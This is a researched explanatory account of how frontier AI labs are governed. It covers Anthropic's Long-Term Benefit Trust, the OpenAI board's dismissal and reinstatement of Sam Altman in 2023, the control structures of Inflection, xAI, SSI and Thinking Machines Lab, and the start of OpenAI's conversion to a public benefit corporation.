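Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and left several ways to revise it, which its outside lawyers described for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of directors, with the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the Trust without the trustees, as a "failsafe" against them.

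The lawyers did not publish the size of that majority. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, AI Lab Watch argued that the secrecy was a bad sign, because Anthropic could have published good terms with little downside. The post also pointed out that stockholders might never need to use the power, because trustees who knew that stockholders could abolish the Trust might avoid provoking them.

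The certificate gives stockholders two ways to approve a change to the Trust, and both became harder in November 2025. Both exclude the Trust's own shares and non-voting preferred stock.

| Way to approve a change | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups each agree | A majority of the founders' voting shares, of the Series A shares and of other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of the Series A shares and 75% of other voting preferred shares |
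| All voting shares together | 75% | 85% |

The first method gave Anthropic's earliest investors a protection that Tallinn never had at DeepMind. The founders and later investors could not use this method to weaken the Trust if Tallinn, Moskovitz and the other Series A investors kept their shares and most of them refused to agree. The founders and later investors could still use the second method, but from November 2025 anyone with more than 15% of the votes could block it.

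After reading the certificate, AI Lab Watch became less worried and tentatively judged the thresholds reasonable. But it could not see the separate Trust Agreement, which governs the trustees. The lawyers' account of the "failsafe" is hard to reconcile with the certificate, because stockholders who wanted to amend the certificate would still need approval from 75% of the board, and the Trust's directors could refuse. The Trust Agreement may contain an easier method.

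According to Fortune (2026), an academic paper comparing the two labs rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but warned about this power, which Fortune called a "kill switch". Both judgments are reasonable. OpenAI's nonprofit directors choose their own successors, whereas most of Anthropic's directors are chosen by the Trust, which has no financial stake. But Anthropic's investors may be able to remove the Trust if they agree almost unanimously that it is costing them too much.

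The public cannot defend the Trust in court. The lawyers wrote that the company can enforce the Trust Agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. An adviser told AI Lab Watch that such terms are normal in Delaware and apply only if the trustees break their own rules, but the people who can sue are mostly the ones the trustees are supposed to restrain.

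### The first trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a search that lasted a year.

| Trustee | Organisation in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity |
| Kanika Bahl | Evidence Action, a charity that runs health programmes in poor countries |
| Jason Matheny | RAND Corporation, a policy research institute |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation |
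| Zach Robinson | Effective Ventures US, an umbrella body for effective altruist projects |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and parts of it took AI risk seriously early on. Karnofsky and Moskovitz were among its most important figures. Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded. GiveWell had recommended Evidence Action's programmes to donors. Christiano was Dario's former housemate and colleague. All five trustees had other careers and no shares in Anthropic, but at least four of them came from the same circles as its founders and first funders.

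Trustees serve one-year terms. They elect their successors but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, who have no veto.

There is a good argument for choosing trustees from a circle like this. In 2023 most company directors had never thought about catastrophic risks from AI, and trustees who did not believe in those risks would have had little reason to confront management about them. Anthropic's trustees also had no rival businesses, unlike some members of DeepMind's safety board, which had failed partly for that reason. The founders' convictions help explain why they offered to give up a majority of the board. Daniela said that investors and employees had generally been "very on board" with the company's mission, so Anthropic could write it into binding documents without serious opposition.

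The drawback is that people who share convictions also share blind spots. If every trustee believes that a careful lab has to build frontier models, none of them is likely to ask whether Anthropic should stop building them. Trustees may also find it hard to dismiss directors they have known for years, or to suspect someone who makes arguments they agree with. Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's largest donors, and his stated beliefs had turned out to be poor evidence of his honesty.

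The Trust's membership later became more varied. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and the Trust had not replaced either by that summer. The existing trustees later appointed Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, in consultation with Anthropic. Bahl and Robinson left around January 2026, when Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge. Shah was then the only one of the original five trustees still serving.

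The newcomers had weaker ties to the founders, so the criticism that the Trust was insular applies much more to 2023 than to 2026. But the Trust also lost Christiano, its only technical AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz wrote in October 2026 that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". These trustees may be more willing to challenge the founders over an ordinary conflict of interest, but they would depend more on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

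## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman, November 2023

When OpenAI set up its capped-profit business in 2019, it left the nonprofit's directors in charge and gave employees and investors a financial stake in the business. On November 16, 2023, four of the six directors signed a document dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive. They announced the dismissal the next day, and on November 21 they agreed to reinstate him. The dismissal is the only known case in which the holders of a founding control right used it against a frontier lab's chief executive.

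### The board's powers and duty

TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains that the nonprofit controlled the business through a wholly owned company, OpenAI GP LLC. Microsoft, the largest investor, had a minority economic interest and no seat on the board. A majority of the directors could appoint or remove a director, and *Non-profit motives*, an article from the time, describes the board as "answerable only to itself".

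The directors almost certainly had the legal power to dismiss Altman. When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described the board's basic responsibility as advancing the mission and preserving the principles of the Charter. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk, told a jury in 2026 that a nonprofit's directors choose and evaluate its chief executive and may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission, Local News Matters reports. OpenAI's lawyer questioned Schizer's knowledge of AI and his ability to value the company's technology, but neither bears on whether a board can dismiss a chief executive.

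### The six directors

Much of the evidence about the directors' ties comes from Musk's lawsuit, including the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* from October 2025 and the depositions that *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) excerpts. The value of Greg Brockman's shares emerged at the trial, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

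| Director | Position in November 2023 | Ties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Held an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, which he used to run | Bloomberg |
| Greg Brockman | President and chairman of the board | Co-founder, with shares worth about $30 billion by 2026 | WIRED |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Co-founder, with vested shares worth about $4 billion | Heath |
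| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora | Quora's chatbot service, Poe, used models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Heath |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Director since November 2018, with no equity in OpenAI | Local News Matters, OpenAI |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | Formerly associated with Open Philanthropy, which had funded OpenAI | *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* |

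At the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer linked Toner to Anthropic through Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky and his wife, Daniela Amodei. In October 2023, Toner had published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought the article was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave the board. But these links are poor evidence of why the directors dismissed Altman. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her with his concerns, and Sutskever had no such links to Anthropic.

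For at least a year, Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal. He testified that he was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd all left during 2023, which reduced the board from nine members to six and the votes needed for dismissal from five to four. Before those departures, the four directors who eventually removed Altman would have needed a vote from one of the three who left. Afterwards, the three independent directors still needed Sutskever, because Altman and Brockman would presumably have voted against them.

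The same six people could not agree on new members. Heath reports that the board considered four AI safety researchers: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman stalled, contributed to the deadlock and generally proposed people with startup backgrounds. Altman would have had a good reason to object to Christiano, who became one of Anthropic's first trustees that year. He also planned to give several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's election campaign while expecting Hurd to rejoin the board, which is harder to defend. He dropped the plan after the three independent directors objected.

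In April 2023 Altman also suggested that D'Angelo step down because of a conflict of interest over Quora's Poe. The directors had already agreed that a conflict became unacceptable when someone was closely involved with a company training competing models, and Quora was not training any. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove a director who had started supervising them more actively.

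### The evidence against Altman

After Sutskever raised his concerns, the independent directors asked him for screenshots. He compiled a 52-page memo, mostly from material that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had given him. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He sent it only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email. He feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

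In McCauley's deposition, she confirmed six incidents that contributed to the decision:

- Altman delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told the directors that an internal safety board had approved three improvements to the GPT-4 model.
- He did not tell them that OpenAI had released a test of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's review.
- He did not tell them about ChatGPT before its release.
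- He falsely claimed McCauley had said that Toner should obviously leave.
- He falsely claimed the legal department had said that GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model, did not need the safety board's review.

The complaint about ChatGPT's release has the broadest support. Toner learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter, and Zilis testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about it, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Zilis had no obvious wish to help Altman's critics, since she sent him a friendly, supportive text after his dismissal.

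Murati testified that Altman's statement about the legal department was false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Sutskever's account of the incident adds little because he got it from her. He never asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misstated, about it, and he later realised that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He also repeated a claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this only from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. He testified that the experience taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

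The directors were also aggrieved that Altman owned OpenAI's startup investment fund, which they learned after D'Angelo heard questions about the fund at a dinner. Altman had been serving as a director who supposedly had no financial interest in OpenAI. In 2026 he testified that he had owned the fund temporarily for tax reasons and had never received money from it (Lopatto and Field, 2026). That is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that he was enriching himself, but it does not explain why the board had not already been told.

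Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He also said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with the board. Sutskever, Murati, Toner, McCauley and Zilis held different jobs and took different sides during the crisis, but all of them described problems with how he shared information. It is fairly clear that he kept the board badly informed, though some of the incidents may have been misunderstandings rather than lies.

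### The five days

On Friday, November 17, the directors told Altman that he had not been consistently candid and, by his account, refused to explain further. He warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop. In the post, they wrote that his lack of candour had hindered the board's ability "to exercise its responsibilities". They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. They expected Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he left with Altman. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had received no warning, but Microsoft said that day that it "remains committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023).

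On Saturday, or possibly Sunday, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. In Sutskever's account, Anthropic would have joined OpenAI and taken over its leadership. He did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or the reverse. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board, where Anthropic's side expressed excitement about the idea but also concern about practical obstacles. Sutskever was "very unhappy" with the idea. He remembered the other directors, especially Toner, as much more supportive, but said the talks ended very quickly because of the obstacles. Drew notes that under such a deal, Dario Amodei might have run the company he had left three years earlier.

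OpenAI had promised in its Charter to help a careful rival that was close to AGI, but Sutskever did not describe anyone invoking that promise. He opposed the merger, so his memory of who favoured it may be unreliable.

McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and calling the dismissal an "evil coup". The American Bazaar reported that within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had completed the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire the two men and much of OpenAI's staff.

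By Sunday Murati was trying to bring Altman back. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch, and publicly stood by its decision to dismiss Altman. Early on Monday Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly. "Directionally very bad," she answered.

On Monday, Nadella offered to hire OpenAI's entire staff to work under Altman at Microsoft. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees, and more than 750 of them signed a letter threatening to accept, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, three days after helping to dismiss Altman, because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed" otherwise.

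Shear then threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Tuesday, November 21, the directors agreed to restore Altman as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats. D'Angelo remained a director, joined on the new board by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

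Microsoft had a say in the search for new directors. Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 candidates. Nadella opposed Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, GeekWire reports. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. The board was legally free to do so, but it was trying to keep a workforce that Nadella had offered to hire.

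### Why a valid power failed

Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors still had a majority on the four-member board. No court ordered them to reinstate Altman, and no rule gave employees or investors a vote. They agreed to bring him back because they would otherwise have controlled a company with almost no staff.

Money was one reason the employees were willing to leave. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, texted Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's shares. The smaller sum averages about $32 million across 770 employees, although co-founders such as Brockman held far more than most. According to press reports at the time, employees were also about to sell some of their shares to investors at a valuation of about $86 billion. A long crisis could have cancelled the sale.

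The testimony does not show how many people signed for this reason. Sutskever, who had about $4 billion at stake, testified that he was not worried about losing it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Fewer employees therefore supported Altman himself than signed the letter.

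Microsoft made the threat to leave believable. It had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, supplied its computers and held a licence to its technology. Nadella later told an interviewer that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Zilis took this to mean complete control and called it "terrifying". Nadella testified that he had been referring to the technology, and that it would not all disappear if OpenAI collapsed, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

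Toner told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. She had a point, because a charity meant to protect humanity from dangerous AI might sometimes need to close its own lab. But closing OpenAI in November 2023 might not have stopped the work, because its staff could have continued it at Microsoft with much of the same technology and no nonprofit overseeing them. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but thought the answer at that moment was "definitely" no.

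Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Nadella testified that it had taken "a massive dependency" on the company, and it had backed Murati on the first day. If most employees had accepted her or Shear, Microsoft would have had a strong reason to keep working with the board. The directors therefore needed to persuade the staff, and they barely tried. Nadella said he never got a clear explanation, and Shear threatened to quit over the lack of one. Murati testified that the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted".

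Murati was partly responsible for that silence. Her complaints and screenshots had helped convince the directors, but Toner testified that she seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team so. Murati did not want to stay as interim chief executive unless the board made its decision look legitimate, but Toner thought Murati's own support would do that. Field reports that Toner believed Murati was waiting to see "which way the wind would blow" without realising that the outcome depended on her. Murati later described her concerns as "completely management related", so she may never have thought they justified dismissing Altman.

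Altman's relationships made the reversal faster. Brockman left with him, Nadella negotiated for him, and Murati texted him about the board's plans. Shear had been in Y Combinator's first group of founders with him in 2005. But Shear took the job and asked for evidence before deciding whom to support, and Murati and Sutskever had both complained about Altman before asking for his return. Fear that OpenAI would collapse explains their behaviour better than friendship does.

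Of these causes, Microsoft's offer probably mattered most, because it meant hundreds of employees could leave together and continue their work. Their equity made them quick to defend the company, and the board's silence gave them little reason to accept the risk the board was taking. Altman's network helped him use these advantages within days, before the directors could recover.

### The law firm's review

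Taylor and Summers formed a special committee and hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, trust between the old board and Altman had broken down, and the directors had acted within their discretion, but his conduct did not require his removal. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. In his testimony, Sutskever also called the process "rushed", blamed the board's inexperience and said it had accepted poor legal advice.

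The firm also concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety. Yet three of McCauley's six incidents involved safety reviews of new models. Both could be true if the directors worried mainly about whether Altman told them the truth, rather than whether a particular model was dangerous. But a board responsible for safe AGI needs accurate reports about safety reviews, so the firm's conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds.

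The new board also had an interest in defending Altman's return. McCauley doubted that Taylor could judge Altman impartially, because Altman had previously proposed him as a director. She recalled that Taylor may have raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict, which counts in his favour. Sutskever knew of no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence. Zilis was most concerned that the firm had not told the public what happened. Without the full report, outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence.

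### Whether a better board could have won

Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city". If he was right, the outcome might reflect these directors' inexperience more than a flaw in nonprofit control. A more experienced board could have interviewed the people Sutskever named in his memo, found a successor who would publicly defend the decision, and prepared an explanation for staff and investors. It might also have given Altman a deadline to improve before dismissing him. With those preparations, the directors might have kept enough employees to make Microsoft hesitate.

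But some of the board's weaknesses came from OpenAI's structure. The directors supervised Altman part-time and relied on him for information, and Toner said she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". They could not openly prepare his dismissal because he and Brockman were also directors. Warning Nadella would have been courteous, but might have given Altman time to organise against them. Even an excellent explanation of the dismissal would not have changed the employees' stake in OpenAI's value or Microsoft's licence to its technology.

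Anthropic's Trust avoids one of these problems. Its trustees sit apart from the company's board, so they can discuss replacing directors without the chief executive in the room. But Anthropic's employees also own shares, and the company buys computing from large investors. Directors elected by the Trust would still have to persuade staff to stay if they dismissed the chief executive.

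## New labs from the same circle, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati each started a new lab after seeing an arrangement for controlling AI fail. Google had refused Suleyman the independent board he wanted for DeepMind. Musk had lost the 2017 argument over who would control OpenAI. Sutskever and Murati had helped remove Sam Altman and then bring him back. At their own companies, they could set different terms. Only Sutskever and Murati could have learned from Altman's dismissal when founding their labs, because Suleyman and Musk had started theirs before it happened.

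### Inflection AI

Suleyman founded Inflection AI in 2022 with Reid Hoffman and the researcher Karén Simonyan. Greylock, the venture capital firm where Suleyman and Hoffman both worked, incubated the company. In 2017 Hoffman had promised $1 billion for the DeepMind founders' plan to leave Google, and he was still a director of OpenAI when he helped start Inflection. The newsletter Turing Post lists Demis Hassabis among the first investors, although he was estranged from Suleyman, his DeepMind co-founder, and was running DeepMind for Google. It also lists Bill Gates, Eric Schmidt, Microsoft and Horizons Ventures, an early backer of DeepMind.

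Inflection's product was Pi, a chatbot meant as a personal assistant and confidant. Inflection AI's *An Inflection point* says the company became a public benefit corporation because "a responsible, safety-first approach matters more than ever". It describes that status as "a legal obligation" to balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests. The company did not announce an outside body like the one Suleyman had sought from Google. By then he, like Hassabis, had lost faith in such structures.

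Inflection's legal form allowed for large commercial ambitions. In October 2023 Suleyman said at an event that he wanted to build a "multi $100 billion business" and hoped to take it public, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence's $100 billion possibility* (2023). The company had raised $1.3 billion that June.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their staff. It took no equity in Inflection and no intellectual property changed hands, according to a Forbes report cited by Fortune (2024). Inflection stopped focusing on the consumer version of Pi, which it had launched less than a year earlier. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, so he had an interest on both sides of the deal.

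Four months earlier, Microsoft had offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff, and the offer alone was enough to defeat OpenAI's board. At Inflection, Microsoft went through with the hiring. A public benefit corporation's duty falls on its directors. It does not require founders or researchers to stay, or bind them at their next employer. Microsoft could therefore acquire most of what made Inflection valuable without taking on its stated purpose.

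Inflection survived as a company. A March 2026 copy of the Wikipedia article *Inflection AI* still describes it as a public benefit corporation, with Sean White as chief executive and Pi as its product. Inflection kept the legal status it had promised, but that status never required it to keep building a personal AI for the public.

### xAI

Musk formed his new lab in Nevada on March 9, 2023, as X.AI Corp., according to *Filing History* (2023), a record from SilverFlume, the state's business portal. He recruited its first researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google, among others. Peterson reported in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal* that it was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to create a "material positive impact on society and the environment".

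On paper, Nevada's reporting rules were stricter than Delaware's. The Decoder reported that xAI would need an outsider to assess its social impact every year and would have to publish a report. A Delaware company has to report only to its stockholders, every two years, and does not need an outside review, according to *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment firm Variant. But as in Delaware, the public could not enforce the company's purpose. Only a director or a large shareholder of xAI could bring a claim, Gizmodo noted.

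In August 2025 CNBC reported, citing Nevada records, that xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation by May 2024. Also in 2024, Musk first sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission.

Musk then merged xAI into his other businesses. In March 2025 xAI bought X, his social network, for $33 billion in stock, and in January 2026 Tesla disclosed that it had invested $2 billion in xAI, Fortune (2026) reports. In February SpaceX acquired xAI in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). At those prices, xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company. On May 6 Musk wrote that he would dissolve xAI as a separate company and that it would "just be SpaceXAI", according to Bernama's *Musk Says XAI To No Longer Operate As Separate Company*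 (2026). SpaceX retired the xAI name that July.

Musk had tried to bring DeepMind into one of his companies in 2013 and OpenAI into Tesla in 2018. With xAI nobody was in a position to refuse. SpaceX's insiders own Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while ordinary investors' Class A shares carry one. Only Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, Fortune (2026) explains. If he owned 42% of the company, all of it in Class B, and everyone else owned Class A, he would have

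(0.42 × 10) ÷ (0.42 × 10 + 0.58) = 88% of the votes.

The published figures are a little lower, presumably because other insiders also hold Class B shares. Fortune gives 79%, while Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) gives 85.1%. Either figure would let Musk choose the whole board, as SpaceX's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, warns investors. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Sutskever refused to sign a deal that they feared would give Musk "unilateral absolute control" of AGI, and he now has something close to that over SpaceX's AI.

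At the trial in April 2026, Musk agreed under questioning from OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and xAI were for-profit companies and that xAI had not open-sourced its newest models. Savitt asked why he had not founded another nonprofit in the eight years since he left OpenAI. Musk answered that he thought OpenAI was his nonprofit, "but they stole it" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). He added, "Why would I create another one?" (Piedmont Exedra). He also said he considered his companies "socially beneficial".

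That is a fair answer to the question Savitt asked. A donor who believes a charity has betrayed him has no duty to start a second one, and xAI raised its money from investors who expected a return. Musk's conduct at xAI also doesn't change OpenAI's obligations to its own donors. But nobody asked him why xAI gave up its benefit status, which was a much weaker commitment than the one he wanted to hold OpenAI to and put no limit on how much money xAI could make. That decision makes it harder to believe that his main concern is the legal form of AI labs, and easier to believe OpenAI's argument that he was trying to slow down a competitor, though he may have had both motives.

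### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later. His co-founders were Daniel Levy, a former colleague at OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple. SSI promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and planned to advance its AI's abilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead".

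SSI planned to sell no product until it had built safe superintelligence. Its founders said this would keep safety work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", ABC News reported. The plan would avoid the commercial distractions that Andrej Karpathy had warned Musk about in 2018.

Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global and SV Angel invested $1 billion in SSI in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and press reports described another $2 billion in March 2025, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (iFeng, 2026). By then SSI was valued at about $30 billion and had no revenue. The site also cites an estimate by the data firm PitchBook that SSI had raised $7 billion before its latest deal, about $4 billion more than the total of those two rounds.

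That deal came in July 2026, when the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to a long-term partnership that will increase SSI's computing power tenfold within a year. It gives SSI access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest hardware (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026). Neither company disclosed the size of the investment, but press reports put it at $5 billion. If those reports are right, SSI has raised about $12 billion, more than the $10 billion of hardware that Sutskever thought in 2017 would be enough for AGI.

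SSI's large funding protects it from commercial pressure for a while, but investors who bought in at a $30 billion valuation will eventually want a return. Nvidia also profits when a lab buys more chips and trains larger models. DeepMind's early backers were patient too, yet within about three years Hassabis had concluded that he had to sell the company.

SSI's founding statement does not define "safe" or name anyone who could stop the lab if safety fell behind, and a public statement is the easiest kind of commitment to change. SSI's certificate of incorporation or investor agreements may contain something firmer, but the company has not publicised any such term. It also has not announced how much voting power Sutskever holds, although he had objected to one person controlling AGI and SSI's only aim is to build something more powerful than AGI. He became chief executive after Gross left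 in June 2025.

Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that SSI might soon reveal its first product, but it does not appear to have launched one since. If SSI sold a model that fell short of superintelligence, it would no longer have only "one product", though it could argue that the sales paid for the rest of the work.

### Thinking Machines Lab

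Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with a team drawn largely from OpenAI. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, became its chief scientist, and Barret Zoph, a former OpenAI vice president, was its first chief technology officer, according to eWeek. Bob McGrew and Alec Radford, also former OpenAI researchers, became advisers. The lab is a public benefit corporation. IoT Evolution World quotes its original aim, a future in which "everyone has access to the knowledge and tools to make AI work" for their own needs. The lab also promised to share its research because "science is better when shared".

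*Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* (Palazzolo and Mascarenhas) reported that the terms of a $2 billion investment gave Murati a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes plus one, enough to outvote them even if they all opposed her. If Altman had held the same right at OpenAI in November 2023, he would have had six votes to the other directors' five, and they could not have dismissed him even with Brockman's support.

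The founding team's shares reportedly also carry 100 times the votes of ordinary shares, so the team could outvote all other stockholders while owning only 1% of the company. Palazzolo, in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage*, lists accepting a takeover offer and firing executives among the decisions that Murati can veto. Nnamdi Okike, a venture capitalist, told Fortune (2025) that such a vote "invalidates the core function of the board". Thinking Machines declined to comment. The evidence for these terms is press reporting, and the company could have changed them in a later round.

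The reported terms don't tie Murati's power to safety. She could use it to block a release that her investors wanted or to force through one that every other director thought dangerous, so if the reports are right, her board is not a check on her. Yet in June 2026, in her first public appearance in 18 months, she reflected on Altman's dismissal and argued that AI has too few structural checks, according to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026).

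The lab has a better record on its stated purpose. It offers a service called Tinker for customising models, and on July 15, 2026 it released its first model, Inkling, with the weights (trained parameters) free to download. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives the mission as building AI that "extends human will and judgment", which is close to the original aim but newly worded. Constantin (2026), in *Thinking Machines Inkling*, notes that the lab admitted the model was not the best available. Releasing a weaker model is a smaller commercial sacrifice than giving away a leading one. It also carries less risk, which matters because nobody can recall weights once people have copied them.

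Around September 2026, Thinking Machines was seeking at least another $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. Thinking Machines and SSI both depend partly on investment from Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia.

### Personal control and outside oversight

| Lab and commitment | Outcome by December 2026 | Date and reason |
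|---|---|---|
| Inflection: public benefit status | Kept | It still had the status in March 2026 |
| Inflection: a personal AI for everyone | Changed | In March 2024 it turned away from the consumer version of Pi |
| xAI: benefit status and a positive impact on society | Dropped | It reportedly ended the status by May 2024 |
| SSI: no product except safe superintelligence | Kept | It has apparently sold nothing else |
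| SSI: safety always ahead of capabilities | Untested | It has released no model that outsiders could examine |
| Thinking Machines: AI that people can adapt to their needs | Kept | It released Inkling's weights in July 2026 |

"Untested" is a generous label for SSI's safety promise, since the lab may already be keeping or breaking it in private.

Anthropic's founders gave outsiders the power to choose directors, but none of the four new labs is publicly known to have done so. People who had lived through the earlier disputes may have given up on outside oversight and kept control for themselves. Murati's case fits this explanation best. She had seen a board dismiss a chief executive without a plan, and she reportedly made sure that no board could dismiss her.

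The other three founders fit this pattern less well. Musk already wanted a majority of OpenAI's shares in 2017, so his control of SpaceX doesn't show that he changed his mind. Suleyman did move away from outside oversight, but the public accounts of Inflection don't show that he took unusual voting rights instead. Sutskever's rights at SSI are unknown. Only one of the four founders is known to have moved towards personal control, and the evidence for that comes from unnamed sources.

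A simpler explanation for Murati's terms is that investors were competing to fund anyone who had run a leading lab, and many founders would take more control if investors offered it. Palazzolo described the terms as the latest example of investors giving AI founders more leverage. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare these labs' certificates with those of AI companies founded in the same years by people who had no part in the earlier disputes. Such disputes don't always lead founders to keep control, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after years of quarrels over power and still planned to give up a majority of their board.

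A reasonable argument for founder control is that it can protect a company's mission from investors. Variant cites the classified advertising site Craigslist, whose founders tried to keep it from becoming more commercial, against the wishes of eBay, a minority shareholder. A Delaware court struck down their main defence against eBay in 2010 because an ordinary company's directors could not put such a mission ahead of shareholders' returns. A founder with a majority of the votes in a company with benefit status avoids that problem, because the law lets directors sacrifice returns for the mission and no investor can replace them for doing so.

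But the same votes let a founder abandon the mission. Stockholders can remove benefit status by a simple majority, as Variant points out, so a founder with most of the votes can remove it alone. The *Investor Brief* from Open MIC, a shareholder advocacy group, argues against such share structures at AI companies because they leave ordinary investors no means of correcting the founder. xAI dropped its benefit status after little more than a year, and the public learned of this only after another year had passed.

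## OpenAI's conversion and the fate of its promises, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI also became a public benefit corporation, but it had more restrictions to undo than the labs its former leaders founded. Since 2019, a nonprofit had controlled its business and a cap had limited what investors could earn. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending nonprofit control, and in May 2025 it said it would end the cap too. The attorneys general of Delaware and California made it keep a form of nonprofit control, but OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025.

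### The December 2024 plan

Investors had given OpenAI a strong reason to change its structure. It raised $6.6 billion in late 2024, and *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that this money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional company without profit caps. Half of a later $40 billion investment from SoftBank also depended on the change.

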